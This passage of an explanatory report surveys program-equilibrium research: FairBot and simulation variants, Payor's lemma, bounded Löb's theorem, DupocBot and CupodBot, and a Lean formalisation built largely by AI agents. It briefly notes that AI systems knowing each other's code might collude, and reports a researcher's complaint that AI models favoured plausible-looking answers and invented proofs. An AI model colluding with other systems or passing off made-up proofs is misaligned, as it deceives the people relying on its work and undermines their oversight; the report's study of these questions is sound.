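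Filan finds the long chains of simulations wasteful. Two FairBots need one proof of fixed length, while the number of simulations grows as 1/ε. Oesterheld replied that a good compiler could detect that the programs are only passing "cooperate" back and forth, and skip to the answer. That would be a small, specialised kind of proof search, so simulation and proof search are less separate than they seem.

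FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld shows in his 2022 note. Let F stand for "FairBot cooperates" and G for "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates". FairBot's code gives □G → F. The other program's code gives F → G, because when FairBot cooperates, that program cooperates whether it copies FairBot's move or skips the simulation. PA therefore proves □G → G, and by Löb's theorem it proves G. A learner can understand the simulation program without any logic, but needs Löb's theorem to see why it and FairBot cooperate.

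Some proof-based programs need less logic than FairBot. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced one that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, the two halves of this sentence are identical, so the proof is trivial. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, the sentence is F → G again, with the new program in FairBot's place, and the proof is immediate.

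PrudentBot needs a small adjustment. It requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore gives PrudentBot a threshold for how often its opponent must defect against DefectBot. If ε is 0.1, this threshold can be at most 90%.

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. Oesterheld told Filan that this may be less foolish than it looks if the opponent's author understands the game. Such an author might choose randomly between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that defects against CooperateBot then gains 2 if the author picked CooperateBot and loses 2 if the author picked the other program, so it gains nothing on average if the two are equally likely. The author would also need a third program to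 check how opponents treat the second, and so on. This is a reasonable argument for cooperating when the opponent's author is strategic, but it doesn't apply to CooperateBots that nobody designed, such as the virus in the example of the person with a cold.

### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is to simulate both opponents. If ε is 0.1, each run then starts 1.8 new runs on average, and the runs multiply faster than they stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, work out the chance that such a process ever ends. If it is h, then

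h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

because the program either stops at once or needs both simulations to stop. For ε = 0.1 the relevant solution is 1/9, so the programs fail to produce an answer about 89% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the third number is the first below ε, so each program treats the game as the third round of an imaginary repeated game. To find out what happened in the second round, it runs everyone's program on the list without its first number. To find out what happened in the first round, it runs them on the list without its first two numbers. That list starts with 0.04, which is below ε, so the programs act without running any simulations. The same simulations repeat many times, but if the programs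 store their results, the expected run time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

With a shared list, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff. This nearly matches Tennenholtz's theorem without requiring the programs to compare source code, and it includes payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. But the correspondence with a repeated game is exact only if the players use the same list and the same ε. The programs also have to punish private randomness where it could hide a defection, which is awkward in a case Oesterheld mentions, where a program needs to choose a secret password.

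Without a shared list, the programs can't reach every outcome. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. Pirates can also hire lawyers. If two of them do, the lawyers enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer alone can't stop a pirate from running off.

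Suppose one pirate runs off with probability 3/4. The other two simulate this pirate with separate random numbers, so at best each independently hires a lawyer with probability 3/4. Both have lawyers 9/16 of the time, and the deviating pirate then gets 9. The other 7/16 of the time, the pirate gets 14 when running off and 10 when cooperating, for an average of 13. Overall, the pirate averages 10.75, which is more than cooperating pays. Punishing this pirate by running off doesn't deter it either. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation here with private randomness alone, as long as they don't punish others by running forever.

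Proof-based programs can reach the same result. Suppose each pirate's program cooperates if PA proves that all three cooperate, and hires a lawyer otherwise. If E is the sentence "all three cooperate", the code gives □E → E, and E follows by Löb's theorem. If one pirate submits a program that ever runs off, PA has no proof of E, provided PA proves only truths. The other two then both hire lawyers, and the deviating pirate gets 9. The solution uses no random numbers because both punishers react to the same fact, that PA has no proof of E. However, it assumes unlimited proof search and programs simple enough to prove things about.

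The pirate game is a problem because its punishment works only if two players apply it together. Cooper and colleagues show that private randomness is enough when payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Each punisher then does some damage alone, so players don't have to punish at the same time.

Simulation can also work better if the players use different programs. In another of their examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. Suppose player 2 is greedy with probability q, and player 1 runs one simulation and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 is fair. Player 2 then earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars on average, which is more than $2 for small positive q. If player 1 runs two independent simulations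 and sends the money only if both are fair, the average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which never exceeds $2. Player 2 can therefore submit a program that is always fair and runs no simulations. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain with private randomness.

### Replacing the proof with a number

Modern AI systems are trained by adjusting large sets of numbers, which suggests a different model of transparency. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace proof search with a continuous function that turns all the players' parameters into probabilities of acting. In the simplest case each player i chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5, and player 1 cooperates with probability

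σ(θ₁ + γθ₂)

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. Player 2's formula is the mirror image. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number.

Suppose both players start near θ = 0 and change their numbers in whatever direction raises their own payoff. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one more percentage point of cooperation by a player lowers that player's payoff by 0.015, and one more point by the opponent raises it by 0.035. A slightly higher θ₁ raises player 2's cooperation γ times as much as player 1's, so it raises player 1's payoff if 0.035γ is more than 0.015, which means γ must be above 3/7.

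Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. At γ = 0.7, players who start near the midpoint move towards cooperation, but if both reach 5, either can gain by moving back down. A player who drops to −5 cooperates 18% of the time while the opponent still cooperates 82% of the time, which raises the player's average payoff from 3 to about 3.9. At γ = 1.5, Todorov and colleagues find that both players choosing 5 is an equilibrium.

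This works because the model fixes γ in advance. At γ = 1.5, a player who chooses −5 against an opponent at 5 still cooperates 92% of the time, so no player can submit anything like DefectBot. Todorov and colleagues also ran versions in which a small neural network shapes the dependence and the players learn it along with their own parameters. Players reached cooperation when they began with a coupling of 1.5, but not reliably when they began with none, even though the network could represent it.

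The model is therefore a poor substitute for FairBot in explaining why a program would make its cooperation conditional. It is more useful for studying what happens when agents that are already transparent undergo ordinary training. Studying it requires calculus and game theory but no logic.

### Payor's lemma

A different way to save effort is to keep the box and use less of the theory around it. James Payor found a cooperation condition that avoids Löb's theorem. The lemma behind it states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof is short:

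1. PA proves x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. By necessitation and distribution, PA proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. Together with the supposition, this gives □x → x.
4. By necessitation, PA proves □(□x → x).
5. The supposition then gives x.

The proof of Löb's theorem requires a self-referential sentence ψ. This proof doesn't use one, so it needs neither the diagonal lemma nor the iteration principle.

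The lemma extends to groups of any size. Let E be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each program cooperate if and only if PA proves □E → E. Each program's cooperation is then equivalent to □(□E → E), and so is E. By the lemma, PA proves E, and everyone cooperates. Some self-reference remains, because E is about programs whose code mentions E, and writing those programs still requires the quine trick. But the argument requires no further self-referential sentence.

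The more obvious design, in which each program cooperates if PA proves E, does need Löb's theorem. The difference shows up in a model with a single level that is below itself, which GL doesn't allow. The obvious design satisfies E ↔ □E, so E can be false at that level, because □E is then false too. With Payor's condition, E can't be false there. If it were, □E would be false, so □E → E would be true, the condition would hold, and everyone would cooperate after all.

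In PA, though, the two designs behave identically, because □(□E → E) implies □E by the Löb axiom, and □E implies □(□E → E) by step 2. *Is there only one FairBot?* observes that different provability-based programs repeatedly turn out to be the same FairBot, and includes Payor's condition among its examples.

Löb's theorem also comes up when we ask whether the group is safe from exploitation. Suppose one member always defects. PA can then prove that E is false, so □E → E is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it can't prove this, by the second incompleteness theorem, so the other members defect. Payor's lemma lets us prove without Löb's theorem that the group cooperates, but the proof that nobody can exploit the group still needs incompleteness.

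### Payor's lemma with probabilities

The proof of Löb's theorem breaks down when the box means high probability instead of provability. Let P be a probability function that a theory can describe, and read □x as "P(x) is greater than p" for some threshold p, such as 0.9. If x and x → y each have probability 0.91, the probability of y may be as low as 0.82, so □x and □(x → y) no longer imply □y. The proof relies on this implication, called distribution, for statements that may not be theorems.

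Payor's proof survives, because it applies distribution only to a tautology. It needs just two conditions:

- If the theory proves x, it also proves that P(x) is greater than p.
- If the theory proves x → y, it also proves that P(y) is greater than p whenever P(x) is.

Given these conditions, the same five steps show that a group cooperates if each program's rule is to cooperate when P(□E → E) is greater than p. A logical inductor meets the first condition only in the limit, and the self-describing probability function of 2013 meets it but can't be computed.

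Safety is a greater problem. Suppose again that one member always defects, so P(E) is 0. The reflection principle requires P to assign accurate probabilities to claims about its own values, so P gives probability 0 to the claim that P(E) is greater than p. The conditional □E → E then gets probability 1 because its first part is false, and everyone else cooperates and is exploited by the defector. The same kind of conditional misled the agent in the five-and-ten problem. PA's inability to prove its own consistency protected the first group, but a probability function that satisfies the reflection principle loses that protection.

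The natural repair is to require that P(E) also be greater than p. But by step 2 this requirement already implies the old condition, so the rule reduces to "cooperate if P(E) is greater than p". Under this rule, the reflection principle allows E to have probability 0 or 1, so cooperation is no longer guaranteed. The probabilistic lemma therefore generalises the proof but does not yet provide a safe probabilistic FairBot.

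### Which results are redundant

| Method | Main assumptions | What it can reach | Three or more players | What a learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing source code | Players agree on an exact text | All of Tennenholtz's payoffs | No special difficulty | Basic game theory |
| FairBot and similar programs | Facts about the other programs are provable | Cooperation without exploitation | Solves the pirate game; no general theorem | Löb's theorem, and GL to check new designs |
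| Simulation with ε | Programs can run one another | Cooperation if rare defection doesn't pay | Nearly all payoffs with shared randomness, fewer without | Probability and recursion |
| Parametric games | Full access to parameters, fixed coupling | Cooperation if the coupling is strong enough | Worked examples have only two players | Calculus and game theory |
| Payor's condition, with proofs | Necessitation and distribution | The same cooperation as FairBot | Any number | The box, plus incompleteness for safety |

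Löb's theorem is no longer needed if the only goal is to get two independently written programs to cooperate in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The ε-grounded FairBot does this with a few lines of code, works even against opponents that nobody can analyse, and takes an afternoon to understand. This result makes Kosoy's doubts about proof search look stronger than they did in 2019, when she sketched her own simulation-based game without a comparable theorem.

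Complete protection from exploitation is harder to replace. In the worked example, a defector gets 1.4 against the ε-grounded FairBot but only 1 against FairBot. The difference may not matter in a game worth a few dollars, but it matters more if one undeserved act of cooperation would be a disaster, or if the temptation to defect is so large that no ε works.

Other methods only partly reproduce PrudentBot's ability to tell CooperateBot from FairBot. A simulation program can include special checks for opponents that never look at its code, but Oesterheld considers such checks unsatisfying tricks. Filan suggests asking whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. That is closer to what a player wants to know, but it is hard to define by simulation, because the opponent reads the program's code, and that code would have to be different for the program to defect.

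Under Cooper and colleagues' assumptions, proofs have an advantage in groups that better simulation can't remove. The pirates can cooperate without sharing random numbers if they use proofs, but provably can't if they use simulation. This advantage matters less if the players can agree on a public source of randomness, which they could in many practical settings.

Simulation is little help with tiling. An agent that wants to approve of a smarter successor can't simulate it in every situation it might meet, and an agent that could would have little need for the successor. Models of trust based on probability and expected utility are more promising replacements for proofs. Understanding the Löbian obstacle takes only acquaintance with the logic, so simulation's limits in tiling are a reason to learn Löb's theorem but only a weak reason to learn to calculate in GL.

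## Open-source game theory, where the logic is still in use

Proofs can do a few things in program games that simulation can't, but a newcomer needs the logic behind them only if people still use it in research, as they do in open-source game theory. Most of the recent work in that field concerns programs that have to stop searching for proofs at some point and act. GL alone does not cover these programs, because its box does not record how long a proof is.

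### Why programs that halt need their own theorem

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues defined it, searches through all proofs, however long, for one that its opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, the search never ends, so nobody could run FairBot on a real computer. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. This version defects if it finds no proof within that limit.

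The old argument that two FairBots cooperate fails under this limit. It needed PA to prove □φ → φ, where φ means that both cooperate. The limited programs react only to proofs short enough for them to find, so their code guarantees only □ₖφ → φ, where □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Löb's theorem does not apply to this weaker statement.

Critch therefore proved a bounded version. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose PA, or a similar system, has a single proof that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. Then there is some number K such that the system proves p(k) for every k above K. (The full theorem also allows limits that grow more slowly than k, down to a certain rate.)

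The proof follows the usual one but keeps count of the characters. It uses a second limit, m, which grows much more slowly than k but faster than the number of digits in k.

1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) for which the system proves, for all k, ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most m characters. The system can check that proof, which takes a somewhat longer proof of □ₘψ(k). Together the two yield a proof of p(k), and for large k the total is still below k characters.
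3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. So □ₘψ(k) → p(k) holds for all large k, and by step 1 this is equivalent to ψ(k).
4. Steps 1 to 3 make up one proof of fixed length that covers every large k. A proof of ψ(k) for a particular k only has to add the number k at the end, which takes about log k digits. For large k, this proof has fewer than m characters.
5. So □ₘψ(k) is true, and by step 3 so is p(k).

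The theorem depends on step 4 being short. A limit of a trillion characters takes only 40 binary digits to write down, so applying the general proof to one pair of programs adds almost nothing to the proof's length.

Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two limited FairBots would do, and at first none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most thought that each program would wait for the other until both searches ran out. Critch also proved that the programs don't need the same code or the same limit. Each must respond to proofs of cooperation up to a length that increases with the size of its opponent's code, and both limits must be large enough.

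### DupocBot, CupodBot and ten open problems

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) renamed the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart is CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". Later work calls them DupocBot and CupodBot.

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone, but it can be exploited if its limit on proof length is low. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. DupocBot is never exploited, even with a low limit.

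Two DupocBots cooperate when k is large enough, as Critch had already shown. The same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped shows that two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot seems the nicer of the two. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty what two DupocBots would do and gave them five minutes to discuss it. Around 95% said the bots would defect.

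Two other programs look for proofs of conditionals. CIMCIC, already paired with the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

The paper lists ten open problems:

- Three ask what happens in a particular match: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID.
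- Two ask for new programs: a PrudentBot with limited searches, and a program for a game with a third action that is even more harmful than defection.
- Three are about the theory: a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem, a version of GL that keeps track of proof lengths, and software that uses it to work out how long each program in a match has to search.
- One asks whether two DupocBots could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer.
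- One asks when a population that contains DupocBots will come to reward cooperation that others can easily verify.

A program that halts in principle may still be too slow to use on an ordinary computer. The search in the paper tries every string of characters in turn. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰ strings of ten characters, and checking a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. Critch and colleagues expect much better search methods to work. They point out that if the search happened to try the right proof first, both programs would stop and cooperate almost immediately.

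If the searches had no limit, someone who can calculate with levels could answer all three questions about matches in a few minutes. For DupocBot against CupodBot, let A mean that DupocBot cooperates and B that CupodBot does. Then A ↔ □B and B ↔ ¬□¬A. At level 0 every boxed statement is true, so A is true and B is false. At level 1, □B is false because B was false at level 0, and □¬A is false because A was true there. So A is false and B is true, and neither changes at any higher level. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, as Critch and colleagues conjectured for the programs with limited searches.

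This doesn't prove their conjecture. CupodBot cooperates because its search for a proof of defection fails. PA cannot prove that an unlimited search fails, because that would prove its own consistency, so the unlimited DupocBot never finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate. But when a limited search fails, PA can always prove that it does, if only by checking every string up to the limit. Whether DupocBot finds such a proof depends on how long the shortest one is, and the levels contain no information about length.

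### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues had considered a shortcut. CupodBot's code is DupocBot's code with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Exchanging the two words everywhere therefore turns each program into the other, which gives the same match with the opposite actions. This is possible only if the two programs act differently. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects.

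They rejected this argument because swapping the words in the two programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. In ordinary arithmetic the actions have to be numbers, say 0 and 1, which have different properties, so a claim about 0 might have a proof of k characters while the shortest proof of the matching claim about 1 is longer.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, chose a proof system in which the exchange works. Their system, S, is PA with two new symbols, c for cooperation and d for defection, and one new axiom:

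(c = 0 ∧ d = 1) ∨ (c = 1 ∧ d = 0)

The axiom does not determine which action is 0. S also includes the axiom with c and d exchanged, and the length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, so exchanging c and d throughout a proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length.

A sentence about DupocBot has to refer to it by a code number, which stays the same when c and d are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains c and d. The expression takes a code that the program shares with its mirror image and specifies which action to put in which place. Exchanging c and d then turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

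This makes the shortcut valid. In S, DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates, for every limit k, however small. The argument uses the symmetry and the fact that S proves only truths, but it doesn't use Löb's theorem.

Strictly speaking, this solves the problem only for S. Critch and colleagues had not specified a system, and the lengths might not match in a system where the actions are fixed numbers. S seems a fair choice because nothing in the game depends on which action is numbered 0, and because the calculation for unlimited programs gives the same answer.

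### What Löb's theorem settled

The match between DupocBot and DIMCID did need the logic. DIMCID is supposed to defect only when cooperating would lead its opponent to exploit it. Critch and colleagues set its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave the answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong, because DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large:

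1. Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q that its opponent defects. "If DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is equivalent to p ∨ q. By DIMCID's code, p ↔ □ₖ(p ∨ q).
2. Anyone who has a proof of p needs only a few more symbols to prove p ∨ q. So if p has a proof that leaves room for those symbols, DIMCID finds a proof of p ∨ q and defects, which makes p true.
3. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p holds for all large k, whatever q is.

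DIMCID makes the same mistake as the agent in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that it will defect makes "I cooperate" false, so the conditional is true whatever the opponent does, and DIMCID defects because of it. Since DIMCID defects, there is no proof that it cooperates, so DupocBot defects against it too.

A reader with working knowledge of GL could have caught the error in the exercise. CooperateBot never defects, so q is false and p ↔ □(p ∨ q) reduces to p ↔ □p. This is Henkin's sentence, whose solution is ⊤.

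According to the paper's main text, Löb's theorem resolves several of the ten problems, but according to the appendix this is the only one it settles outright. For CupodBot against CIMCIC, Duclaux and colleagues show how the outcome depends on which of two proofs fit within k symbols. If CIMCIC can find the proof it needs, both programs cooperate. If it can't but CupodBot can find its own proof, both defect. If neither can, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Nobody knows which of these happens.

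Proving that a search has failed can take more symbols than the search was allowed. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, and cooperate only if it finds one. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and S would have proved something false, so the search fails and the program defects. "The program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer, which makes it a version of Gödel's sentence with provability limited to proofs of that length.

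The extra length needed to prove that a search fails is connected to consistency. If S had a contradiction, it could prove anything, including whatever a program was looking for, so a proof that a search fails also shows that S has no short contradiction. For any fixed n, S can prove that it has no contradiction of n symbols or fewer. This proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some positive number ε, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether about n symbols are enough. They compare twelve programs and determine the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible matches. The other nine depend on this question.

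It also weakens Critch and colleagues' answer about PrudentBot. They show that a limited version exists by writing one, which cooperates if it can prove, within k symbols each, that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. But the original PrudentBot ran its DefectBot test in the stronger theory PA+1, and without PA+1 it defects against copies of itself. A limited program might make up for the weaker theory with a higher limit on the second search, but this one uses the same limit for both. If the proofs of failure turn out to be too long, it defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues try, including DupocBot and itself, just as DefectBot would.

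In the table, the results for unlimited programs come from calculating with levels.

| Match | Unlimited searches | Searches of up to k symbols |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate, for large k |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect | Both defect, for large k |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | The same, for every k in S |
| DupocBot and DIMCID | Both defect | Both defect, for large k |
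| CupodBot and CIMCIC | CupodBot cooperates, CIMCIC defects | Open |
| DupocBot and PrudentBot without PA+1 | Both defect | Open |

In the four examples where the limited match has a known outcome, the unlimited match has the same outcome. GL is therefore a good guide to what to try to prove, though four examples are too few to show that it is always right.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations relevant to the question about populations. They started 1,000 populations with random proportions of eight programs and let the more successful programs spread. Every population ended in full cooperation, with DupocBot making up at least 15% of each. When they added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. The simulations use one set of payoffs and assume that the proofs of failure are too long to find. They do not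 establish the general conditions that Critch and colleagues asked for.

### The price of a Löbian proof

Levine's survey of mathematical fields starts with logic and game theory, and Löb's theorem is central to that section. Levine ends each section with an open problem for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. The first problem, on logic, concerns the length of proofs.

Let S now be any suitable proof system, and suppose it proves □P → P in at most k symbols. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. How long can the shortest proof of P be? Levine asks for the smallest function F such that

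if S proves □P → P in at most k symbols, then S proves P in at most F(k, |P|) symbols

where |P| is the length of the sentence P. The box here has no limit. Levine would like a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard system. He also suggests a version with a game attached, which is to calculate an actual number above which two limited FairBots cooperate. As a first step, somebody could program a search in a weak system for two specific programs and record the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

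Existing proofs show that such a number exists without giving its value. Critch and colleagues assumed that checking a proof takes a number of symbols proportional to its length. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this assumption by proving that, in their system, this number is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. That bound is enough for the theorem, but it makes the required k enormous. Step 2 of Critch's proof involves checking a proof of more than log k symbols, so k must be greater than (log k)¹⁶. Even if every constant is 1, this requires k to be at least about 3 × 10³², ignoring trivially small values. No computer could store a proof that long. Two DupocBots may well cooperate at far lower limits, but this argument doesn't prove it.

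An answer to Levine's question would help in assessing Kosoy's doubts about proof search. If the threshold is a few thousand symbols, engineers might be able to build agents that cooperate by Löbian reasoning. If it is astronomically large, the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, is the better design for almost any purpose.

### How many people work on this, and what they need to know

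The proof-based side of open-source game theory is very small. The work on it since 2016 described in this report has about a dozen authors, several of whom have moved on to other subjects or mainly work on them. The question about DupocBot and CupodBot stayed open for four years, although the idea behind the solution takes only a few pages to explain, which suggests that few people were working on it. Levine writes that nearly all of the possible designs are unexplored, so a newcomer would have many problems to choose from but may struggle to find colleagues or a job.

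The area has a reason to grow, because AI systems that know a lot about each other might collude. Duclaux and colleagues became interested in it for that reason. But most of their results on collusion come from equilibrium calculations and simulations, and a researcher who joined them might spend more time on game theory than on logic.

Basic familiarity with provability logic is enough to understand why two DupocBots cooperate and to follow the argument about exchanging the actions. Designing a new program takes working knowledge, as the mistake about DIMCID shows. Three specialists published it, though a single line of GL would have corrected it.

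Working on Levine's problem, or on the requested version of GL that tracks proof lengths, requires more than any of the depths of study described earlier. It requires knowing how arithmetic codes proofs and verifies its own proof checking, which deep training covers, and some proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, which a course on GL may not teach. A newcomer from AI safety would therefore need a lot of background in mathematics, though Levine is right that a mathematician needs none in AI safety.

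### Machine-checked proofs

Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematics in a formal language and a small core, the kernel, checks every step. Two projects have used it to formalise work on programs that read each other's code. According to Duclaux and colleagues, A. M. Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, with unlimited proof searches. The project by Duclaux and colleagues covers limited proof searches and measures the length of every proof.

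The Lean code contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, with no gaps in the proofs and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The team designed the definitions, statements and structure, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The project took about two months. For individual matches, people wrote some of the proofs by hand, and an AI agent produced others by trying steps and checking them with Lean's kernel.

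The largest part, 96,000 lines, proves that S can verify its own proof checking within a bound, the polynomial of degree 16. Critch had only argued that such a bound was reasonable to expect, and the Utrecht students studied the unbounded version in their course. Agents wrote the 96,000 lines with only five days of recorded changes.

In their statement on AI use, Duclaux and colleagues say they used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to check mathematical arguments, find literature and help write the paper, but not to propose hypotheses, interpret results or decide the direction of the research.

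Demski's experience had been much worse. In a forum discussion about tiling, he complained that AI models favored answers that looked good over correct ones, and made up proofs so often that they were worse than useless to him. He thought they could really help with tiling and other technical AI safety work if somebody fixed this.

Lean largely fixes this problem for any statement that somebody has already formalised. Its kernel rejects an invented proof however convincing it looks, so Duclaux and colleagues did not have to trust anything their agents wrote. Levine says AI systems have only very recently begun to take part in mathematical proof and discovery, often producing a machine-checkable proof as part of the output. Demski told AFFINE that he has since found a recent model much more helpful. But his work on trust is at an earlier stage than the theory of modal agents. Lean can't check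 a tiling theorem until somebody has stated it, and researchers still disagree about how to formulate one.

### Does this make the training less useful?

Newcomers may be able to leave provability logic to machines, and the evidence for this is fairly strong for derivations. Proving that a theory can verify its own proofs is among the most laborious parts of deep training, and agents have now done a harder version in full detail. A student who learns these proofs only to produce more like them is competing with software that is already faster.

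One could instead conclude that knowledge of the logic matters more, because someone must still state the right theorem and notice a wrong one. In a general example from Levine, a proving tool returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. The kernel accepts the proof because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it was given.

The work of Duclaux and colleagues contains real cases of this kind. Lean can confirm that their limited PrudentBot defects against a given opponent, and it can confirm what happens between DupocBot and CupodBot in S. A reader still has to judge whether a program that may never cooperate should be called PrudentBot, and whether S is a fair reading of the question that Critch and colleagues asked. Those judgments require knowing why the original PrudentBot used PA+1 and why the coding of the actions matters.

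The mistake about DIMCID fits either conclusion. A person who knew GL could have spotted it, but so could software, since a search would never have found a valid proof that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot for large k. The authors couldn't have known from that failure alone whether the claim was false or just hard to prove. They would have had to doubt the claim enough to try proving the opposite, and an AI agent could try that too.

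On balance, proof software reduces the value of deep training more than the value of working knowledge. It takes over long derivations, which are most of what deep training adds, and leaves people to choose definitions and judge results. Deep training keeps more of its value for someone who wants to lead a project like this one, because the people who led it had to know that the missing piece was a bound on the computation needed to check proofs before they could ask an agent to find one.

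Even readers who only want to trust the results need some logic. Duclaux and colleagues identify ten definitions that everything else depends on, including those of the limited box, the length of a proof and the names of programs. Readers can skip the other 159,000 lines, but to check those ten definitions they have to understand what each one ought to mean.
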